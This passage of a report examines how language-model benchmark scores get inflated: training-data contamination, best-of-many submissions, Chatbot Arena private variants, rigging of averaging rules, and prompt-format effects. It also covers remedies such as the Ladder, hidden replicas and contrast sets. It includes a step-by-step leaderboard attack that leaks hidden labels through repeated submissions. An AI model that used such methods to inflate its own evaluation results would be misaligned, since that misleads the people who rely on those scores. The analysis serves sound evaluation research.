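*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) later reported the same asymmetry. Data selected for three tasks led to scores about 1.7 points lower than randomly selected data did on a different suite, CSR7. Data selected for CSR7 improved scores on both CSR7 and the three tasks. A test on one pair of benchmarks could therefore suggest either that targeting generalises or that it does harm, depending on which benchmark was the target.

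Developers have a strong incentive to use such methods. A model trained on BETR's selection needed 35% to 55% of the computing power that models trained with the best earlier filters needed to reach the same score on the ten core benchmarks. More recently, *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reported an average improvement of 4.9% over random selection on its target benchmarks.

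### What can be inferred about frontier models

These experiments used fairly small models with known training data. The leading commercial models are much larger, and their developers keep the training data secret, so outsiders have to look for traces of that data in what the models write.

Some language models show traces of having seen test questions in training. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 prompted three other models about the benchmark's tasks, changing its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the official fix for one problem from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, wrote out the fix with the correct line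 numbers.

The training data for all three models therefore included at least some of the problems or their solutions. OpenAI does not report how many tasks were affected or estimate how much this raised scores. Exposure could help by supplying details missing from a task description. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, including one whose tests require a setting, "edit_only", that the description does not specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that the setting appeared in a later version of the software, but this information could have come from public release notes rather than the benchmark.

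OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and weaker signs of contamination. After the best scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI examined that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model with public weights but secret training data, also shows signs of exposure to hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier check of the model on the tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task is to write a harmony in the style of Bach, and its instructions don't give vocal ranges. When prompted to list its instructions, the model listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. It might have guessed them, since textbooks give similar ranges. However, according to an automatic judge, the model also wrote out rules found only in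 the hidden tests while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In the earlier check, the model kept following such a rule even after researchers had changed the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain by guessing.

A fall in scores on altered tasks is weaker evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that changing the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may simply be harder, as the new photographs in ImageNetV2 were. Newly written replicas of old tests may also be harder than the originals.

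The evidence about semantic duplicates in frontier training data is indirect. Spiesberger and colleagues expect more of them there than in Olmo 3's training data, because the collections are larger and developers now generate reworded text on purpose. That seems likely, but more duplicates would not necessarily inflate benchmark scores further, because fresh text dilutes contamination and the effects of reinforcement learning and model size vary between experiments.

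Benchmark-targeted selection is just as hard for outsiders to detect. Even if a frontier developer used it, its effects might differ from those in Apple's 7-billion-parameter models. The best share of the data to keep rose with training compute, from about 3% to about 30%, and a looser filter keeps more text unrelated to the target benchmarks. Giving all models the same preparation before the test is one way to compare them despite such hidden differences.

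The best-documented cases of contamination come from open models because outsiders can read their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, a conclusion that would penalise its developers for publishing data that others keep secret.

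## Selection, repeated submission and averaging on leaderboards

A ranking can mislead even when no model has trained on the test questions or similar ones. Every benchmark score includes some luck, so a developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes the best result is partly selecting for luck.

### The best of 25 equal models

Suppose a developer has 25 versions of a model, each of which would get 80% of all possible questions right. The benchmark has 500 questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score, is

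√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

If a developer tests 25 versions of a model on 500 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%, most will score between 78% and 82%. The developer then publishes only the highest score. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest will be on average 1.97 standard errors above the mean, or about 83.5%. The same version would average 80% on 500 new questions. A rival model with a true accuracy of 82%, submitted alone, would usually rank below the published version.

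This calculation assumes that the versions' errors are independent, as they would be if each version answered its own random set of questions. But all versions usually answer the same questions. If those happen to be easy, every score rises together, so only luck specific to one version can put it ahead of the others. When the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

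| Versions tested | Expected excess, independent errors (points) | Expected excess, correlation of 0.75 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so their scores can be highly correlated. The same can be true of models from unrelated teams. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) split the test data of a real competition at random 20 times and found that the scores of the 50 best submissions mostly rose and fell together.

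### Repeated feedback and the Ladder

In the example, all 25 versions existed before the test. A developer who sees each score before building the next version can inflate the result much further, because every score carries some information about the test answers.

Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Participants receive the test inputs without the labels and submit a list of guesses. For yes-or-no labels, the attack works as follows:

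1. Submit many random lists.
2. Keep the lists that scored 50% or better.
3. For each test item, take the majority answer among the lists kept.

Each of these lists agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up the small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random lists scored on 4,000 labels would produce a combined list with about 61% accuracy on the leaderboard. It would score 50% on any other labels, since the attacker never looked at the inputs. With k submissions and n labels, the inflation grows like √(k/n), whereas picking the best of k lists fixed in advance inflates the score only by about √(log k / n).

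Kaggle restricted how often participants could submit, and held back part of the test set for the final ranking. This protects the final result but leaves the public leaderboard open to overfitting. The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's alternative, restricts what participants can learn from each submission:

1. Choose a step size η, for example one percentage point.
2. Compute the new submission's error on the test set.
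3. If the error is below the participant's record by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. It becomes the new record.
4. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

A participant whose submission fails at step 3 learns nothing except that it failed. The record can fall by η only about 1/η times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little. The proof counts the sequences of feedback that so few changes allow, and shows that the test set is probably accurate for every model that any of those sequences could lead to. If Rₜ is the published record after t submissions, then with high probability

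max over t of |lowest true error so far − Rₜ| ≤ O((log(kn) / n)^(1/3))

The guarantee holds no matter how participants choose their submissions. No leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n).

The Ladder's guarantee is weak with 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, where the bound is about 22 percentage points even at the best step size. The Ladder performed better in experiments than this bound suggests. Under a version of the attack strengthened against it, its published score stayed within the error expected from chance, while Kaggle's method gave a strongly biased score.

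For these experiments, Blum and Hardt used a version of the Ladder without a fixed step size. A submission must beat the record by more than one standard error of the difference between the two, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences in error. Competing submissions make many of the same mistakes, so this standard error is small and the Ladder can detect fairly small improvements.

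They also reran a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the few submissions that changed position in the top ten moved by only one or two places. The Ladder did no harm, but the competition had shown little overfitting, so the rerun could not show much benefit. Of the ten best public submissions, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader on the held-back data.

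Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often follow the Ladder algorithm without meaning to. Anyone who uses a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old record learns about as little from it as the Ladder would reveal. This may be one reason why ImageNetV2 showed so little sign that models had been tuned to the original test images.

The protection weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require about ten times as many labels.

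### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, has no fixed test set. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

On the Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

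*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests. The paper discloses that several of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. The team found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants under false names and did not have to publish the scores of the ones they dropped. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate vision leaderboard. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The team found no private variants from academic laboratories.

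Two identical copies of one Cohere model, submitted to test how much chance alone could contribute, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though that gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores had overlapping error bars, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the best of many scores exploits that noise. Because different visitors judge each variant, the variants have few questions in common, and little of the noise cancels when their scores are compared.

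The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and one of about 50 points from 20. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh's team chose, and that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality. In their own simulation, which started from real Arena data, luck added about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

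The error bars on the identical copies, about ±21 points, allow a rough check. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would score about 21 points too high. This is closer to the operators' figure than to 100, but it is still enough to gain several places, since four models fitted into a gap of 17 points.

LMArena adds that the bias fades after release because the published model keeps collecting new votes. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and gets 3,000 more, the excess in its score should roughly halve. The advantage of a variant that visitors actually prefer will not fade, and LMArena considers finding such variants a proper use of a benchmark. That is reasonable when the aim is to please Arena visitors, but the variant they prefer may not be the best one for other users.

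LMArena defended its testing policy as fair, saying that it had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine variants in early 2025. It also promised that when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The programmer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first public replies had skipped the main issue, that developers could drop their weaker variants without anyone seeing the scores.

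### What Arena data is worth

Private variants also give developers data, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of the contests. The highest daily share for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

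LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also disputed a claim that open models had received only 8.8% of the contests, and put the share at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's estimate for models with public weights brings the total to nearly 39%.

Old prompts help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three different mixtures of training data and compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers.

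| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning (%) | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. The evidence for that is weak, because a multiple-choice test would hardly reflect an improvement in conversation. Chat prompts from another source would have been a better comparison. The MMLU score also fell more with 30% Arena data than with 70%, so the drop may have little to do with how much Arena data was used.

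LMArena objected that ArenaHard, which has fixed prompts and no human voters, is not the Arena. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with those of the Arena. But that correlation describes models in general and could be weaker for models trained on Arena prompts. In the experiment, training on Arena data greatly improved results on Arena-like prompts judged by an AI model. No one has measured how many points it would add on the Arena itself.

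Retiring models can also distort the rankings. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the operators officially listed only 47 as retired. Visitors' prompts change over time. By late 2024, for example, more were in Russian. A retired model's score is still based on the earlier mix of prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

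### Averaging rules and benchmark rigging

Most language-model leaderboards combine scores from many tasks, and the rule for combining them affects how easily a developer can reach the top. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of election rigging, in which tasks are the voters, models are the candidates, and training a model on a task's test data is like bribing a voter to rank a candidate higher.

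They define the robustness of a leaderboard B against a target model A as the smallest number of tasks on which its developer must train to put it in first place:

k(B, A) = min { |S| : A ranks first under B after training on the tasks in S }

A model that already leads has a value of zero. In their calculations, training raises the target's score to 100% on every task in S and changes nothing else. They compare four rules:

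- **Arithmetic mean:** average the scores over all tasks.
- **Median:** take the middle score.
- **Mean win rate:** for each task, compute the share of models that the target matches or beats, then average these shares.
- **Pairwise majority:** the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks.

The value of k was calculated for every model on two collections of tasks, and the table gives the median over all models. One of the collections, BIG-Bench Hard, is a set of reasoning tasks.

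| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

A hypothetical example shows why mean win rate is much harder to rig than the arithmetic mean. Suppose the leader averages 70% over 24 tasks and the target scores 50% on each. The target is 20 × 24 = 480 points behind in total. Training on a task raises its score there to 100%, a gain of 50 points, so ten tasks are enough to take the lead. Now suppose the leader beats 95% of the other models on average and the target beats half of them. The target is 45 × 24 = 1,080 points of win rate behind, and first place on a task again adds 50, so it needs 22 tasks. Mean win rate is harder to rig because it ignores the size of each win, whereas the arithmetic mean lets a perfect score far above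 the leader's average make up for weakness on other tasks.

The medians describe a typical model, which on BIG-Bench Hard has no chance of winning honestly. A developer with a strong model needs fewer tasks to reach first place under any rule. By Gordienko and colleagues' percentages, about 44 of the 4,507 models could do so with five tasks or fewer under the arithmetic mean, 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority was therefore the safest rule against strong contenders on that benchmark.

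Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks is NP-hard under mean win rate. This hardness gives little protection in practice, because standard software found the exact answer for every model in both collections.

#### If other scores change too

Earlier experiments contradict the assumption that training on some tasks does not affect scores on others. Training on data selected with BETR for a single benchmark often lowered scores on other benchmarks, and training on semantic duplicates of MBPP exercises raised HumanEval scores.

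The invented example can show how much such side effects matter. In the table, "other tasks" are tasks the developer did not train on.

| Effect of training | Tasks needed, arithmetic mean | Tasks needed, mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on trained tasks, other tasks unchanged | 10 | 22 |
| Other tasks: score −5 points, win rate −10 | 11 | 22 |
| Other tasks: score +5 points, win rate +10 | 8 | 21 |
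| Only 80% on trained tasks, other tasks unchanged | 16 | 22 |

Moderate side effects hardly change the comparison, but the assumption of perfect scores matters more. If training raises scores only to 80%, the arithmetic mean becomes much harder to rig, while the difficulty of rigging mean win rate stays the same as long as 80% is enough for first place. Real training often falls short of 100%. Olmo 3, for example, solved only 63% of the MBPP exercises whose exact copies it had trained on. The true advantage of mean win rate is therefore probably smaller than 22 tasks against 13. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the developer.

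Training on some MMLU subjects should improve scores on the rest, because all 57 use the same multiple-choice format. A developer could therefore probably reach first place by training on fewer than 44 of them.

A weakness of mean win rate is that the order of two models can depend on which other models are listed. Suppose model A scores 90 and 50 on two tasks and model B scores 80 and 60. Each wins one task, so their win rates are equal. Adding three models that score 85 and 40 puts A ahead, because they beat B on the first task and never beat A. Adding three that score 70 and 55 instead puts B ahead. On a leaderboard that accepts uploads from anyone, a developer could exploit this without training on test data. HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, used mean win rate at first but chose mean scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly because of this dependence.

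### A single character between examples

Scores depend on how a test presents its questions, even when the questions, the models and the averaging rule are fixed. Language-model tests often show a few solved examples before the real question, with a separator between them. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the separator, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols.

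| Model | Difference in MMLU accuracy between best and worst separator (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 |

Su and colleagues could put any of the models they compared in first place by choosing the separator. Larger models were not less sensitive to this choice. On a test of everyday knowledge, scores varied with the separator by 29.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and by 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

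The difference between the best and worst of 30 results exaggerates the usual effect of changing the separator, much as the best of 25 scores exaggerates a model's ability. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but it averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark was an extreme case. That standard deviation is still several times the gap between neighbours on most leaderboards, so scores from laboratories that use different separators are not comparable.

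Su and colleagues found partial remedies. Specifying the separator in the prompt raised Qwen's MMLU score by 14.2 points, and line breaks and exclamation marks generally worked well as separators. All the models in the study date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Setup affects the newest models too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 in its results table. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model had help from a "provider adapter", software suited to OpenAI's models.

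The organisation had tested the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, both with the adapter and on its standard setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The standard setup gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and a model's only record of earlier moves is the notes it keeps. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history instead of dropping it. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter.

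The setup also changed how much reasoning affected scores. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it could do. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning level. At the highest level, the run cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 on the standard setup.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) were the same retained reasoning and condensed history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize answered that a standard setup keeps comparisons between developers fair.

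Both positions are sound, because the two setups measure different things. Customers who use OpenAI's own software will get something closer to the adapted result. The standard result is better for comparing models, or for judging how well a model performs without software designed for it. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% directly with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is a mistake, because both the model and the setup changed. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

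Changing the setup for one model can also affect a ranking. In ARC Prize's table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 with the two settings switched on. ARC Prize has since said it will report both kinds of result and label them.

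## Test sets that are hidden, renewed or deliberately varied

A standard setup makes scores easier to compare, but they can still be inflated if developers already know the questions or if the answers follow a pattern that models can learn. Benchmark designers have tried hiding the questions, replacing them regularly, editing them so that the right answer changes, generating them from templates, and keeping only those that a current model gets wrong. Each method blocks only some ways of inflating a score.

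### GSM1k, a hidden replica of GSM8K

Hiding a test keeps its questions out of training data. If the hidden test closely matches a public one, the gap between a model's two scores is a rough measure of how inflated the public score is. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built such a test, GSM1k, with 1,205 new problems closely modelled on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. People wrote all the new problems without language models, and the data company Scale AI paid them about $180,000 for writing and checking.

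A drop in scores on new problems means little if those problems are harder, as ImageNetV2 showed. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched the new and old sets on the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. Workers who tried to pick out one new problem from among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

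The table averages the results by model family. A positive number means models did worse on the new problems. The second prompt used worked examples from outside GSM8K.

| Family (number of models) | Average drop, standard prompt (points) | Range across models | Average drop, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi (2) | 5.8 | 3.5 to 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Xwin-Math (3) | 5.3 | 3.4 to 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Phi (6) | 3.8 | 1.1 to 6.3 | 2.3 |
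| Llama 3 (4) | 3.5 | 1.1 to 6.2 | 0.3 |
| Mistral (10) | 2.3 | −0.1 to 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemma (4) | 2.0 | −0.1 to 4.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (4) | 0.1 | −1.2 to 0.9 | −1.2 |
| Gemini (4) | −0.7 | −3.8 to 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude (4) | −0.8 | −2.2 to 0.9 | −0.8 |

For a model that solves about half the problems, chance alone can produce a difference of up to four points, so drops across a family of models are better evidence of inflated scores than any single drop. Several families of small open models had inflated scores, while the leading commercial models of 2024 had little or no inflation. The drops were also modest: Phi-2, for example, fell from 56.6% to 50.4%, so it could still solve half of the problems it had never seen.

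Leaked questions explain only some of the drop in scores. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest. One model based on Mistral lost 7.2 points although it assigned that text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data similar to GSM8K, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. A hidden replica can show the combined effect of leaked questions and these practices, but not how much each contributed.

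Test sets are also hard to keep secret. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send their questions to the companies that run those models, so they kept some problems in reserve. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025.

### Private benchmarks saturate too

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level reached so far. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

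R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more).

This is weak evidence about whether hiding a test prevents gaming. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could reveal only a very large difference. The index also doesn't measure inflation, because scores bunch together both when developers have all tuned their models to a test and when the best models have all learned the task.

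GSM1k illustrates the second case. The five best models on it in 2024 scored between 89.2% and 92.9%, which gives an index of about 0.75. Yet all five scored within 1.5 points of their GSM8K results, so their GSM8K scores were hardly inflated.

The index also depends on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error with the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that huge benchmarks do not dominate the results. With the actual number, GSM1k's index would be practically zero. When they used the actual number for all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% kept the same label, such as "high" or "moderate". Another of their main findings, that larger test sets saturate less, follows partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.

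Hiding the test set is probably not enough on its own. It stops developers from training on the test questions, but those who know the format can still train on similar ones. Each published score also reveals a little about the hidden answers unless the organisers limit that feedback, for example with the Ladder algorithm.

### Replacing a test, and the withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

Regularly replacing test questions limits the damage from leaks, because old questions drop out of use. LiveBench, for example, periodically adds new and harder questions. Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automating Benchmark Design* that people must still write and update such benchmarks, which is especially laborious for tasks that need a simulated environment.

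Their alternative starts from a template with adjustable settings, such as grid size and number of moves. One language model proposes settings, a program generates problems with known answers, and a second model, the target, attempts them. The first model then adjusts the settings for up to ten rounds to bring the target's accuracy close to a chosen level. On three kinds of task, the final accuracy differed from the chosen level by an average of 5 to 13 points. This method makes new questions easy to produce, but only of kinds that a program can generate and mark.

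Most benchmarks have no replacement schedule and stay in use until somebody finds them too flawed. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems in which a model's code must pass hidden tests taken from the original fix. Three experts reviewed each task before the benchmark was released in August 2024. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

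OpenAI then audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. One task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One original fix had dealt with three bugs, and its tests check all three, but the task describes only one.
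- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

By these figures, about 82 of the 500 tasks were nearly impossible to pass by programming skill alone. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% left little room for real improvement. Further gains would depend increasingly on models having seen the original fixes. OpenAI had found traces of those fixes in every leading model it tested, and it stopped reporting the score in February 2026.

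The replacement it recommended, SWE-Bench Pro, lasted about five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two audits of the 731 public tasks: one by AI agents, which found faults in 27.4%, and one by engineers, which found them in 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty. The best model at the time scored 80.3%, so on that estimate at least ten points of its score must have come from faulty tasks. Some of the faulty tasks had tests so lax that incomplete fixes could pass, and a model may have solved others from memory.

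Withdrawing a benchmark stops people from relying on a bad measure, but it also interrupts the record of progress. OpenAI's part in both decisions is also awkward, because it competes on these benchmarks with its own models.

### Contrast sets

New questions written in the same way as the old ones usually contain the same shortcuts. Contrast sets address this with small edits to existing test items that change the right answer but keep most of the wording. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues introduced the method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) and had experts, often a dataset's own designers, write the edits for ten datasets.

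In one dataset, the task is to judge whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. An original sentence describes two chow dogs face to face in one image, and an expert made it false by changing "chow dogs" to "cats". A model that relies on the phrase "face to face", or on the style of true sentences, will give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong.

On this dataset, a leading model's accuracy fell from 76.4% on the original items to 61.1% on the edited ones. On film reviews, where the task is to tell praise from criticism, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of groups in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. Consistency was 77.8% for the film reviews but only 30.1% for the photographs, so the model got at least one version wrong in most photograph groups.

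A contrast set tests whether a particular model depends on the clues in a dataset, whereas partial-input baselines show only that the clues exist. Contrast sets take a lot of work to build because each edit requires expert judgement. They cover only the edits that the experts think of, and developers can train on similar edits once the set is public.

### CheckList's behavioural tests

An average score can hide a complete failure on one kind of input. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore borrowed a practice from software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*. Testers list the abilities a system should have, such as handling negation or names, and write many short examples for each, mostly from templates. CheckList has three types of test:

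- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple cases with known answers. "I didn't love the food" is negative.
- **Invariance tests** make a change that should not affect the answer. Replacing Chicago with Dallas in a message to an airline should leave its sentiment the same.
- **Directional tests** make a change that should move the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" should not make a message more positive.

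The last two types need no labelled data, because testers only compare a system's answers before and after the change.

Commercial sentiment systems did badly on some very simple tests. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Microsoft's and Amazon's systems were wrong every time and Google's about 90% of the time. In a separate experiment, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many faults as those who didn't.

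CheckList makes it harder to hide a weakness behind a good average score. It works less well as a leaderboard, since a developer can easily generate training sentences from the same templates. Passing a test shows only that a system handles short, artificial sentences of that type.

### GSM-Symbolic and problems with new numbers

Templates can also test whether a model has memorised particular problems. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible. They then generated 50 versions of each problem. Having memorised an original answer would not help a model solve the new versions.

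They also made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A harder version adds a further drop to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the hour costs $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off bills over $10, which makes the answer $18.

Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds an irrelevant clause to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

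| Model | Original 100 problems (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Two extra conditions (%) | Irrelevant clause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

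Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and do not reason logically. The drops in accuracy on problems with extra conditions are poor evidence for this, because those problems take more steps and people would make more mistakes on them too. The argument therefore rests mainly on the drops caused by new numbers and irrelevant clauses.

### Objections to GSM-Symbolic

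The first objection is statistical. To decide whether a drop was real, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared a model's 50 new scores with its score on the original problems, which they treated as exact. But a score on 100 problems has a standard error of three to five points for most of these models. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, uses their paper as a case study in weak statistics. In reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant if both scores are treated as uncertain, as the post assumes. The drop across many models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 original problems. If those happened to have easy numbers, every model's score would drop on the new versions.

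Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new problems do contain larger numbers. They retested 20 open models and fitted this equation to each model's answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b · v + c · γ + u

Here v is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the problem. The term u is the difficulty of the underlying problem, which an original shares with its 50 versions. If b is clearly below zero, a model does worse on new versions even after allowing for larger numbers.

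Without the γ term, only eight of the 20 models changed significantly, and including it removed the effect in four of them. For five of the eight, the change was not significant under any of the four alternative prompts, two of which had the model write a short program to do the calculation. Phi-2 still did significantly worse on the new versions under both prompts that asked for an answer in ordinary language.

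A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because 100 original problems are too few to detect a small one. But the retest leaves evidence of something much more limited than a general failure to reason: a drop in a minority of small models, with causes that differ between models.

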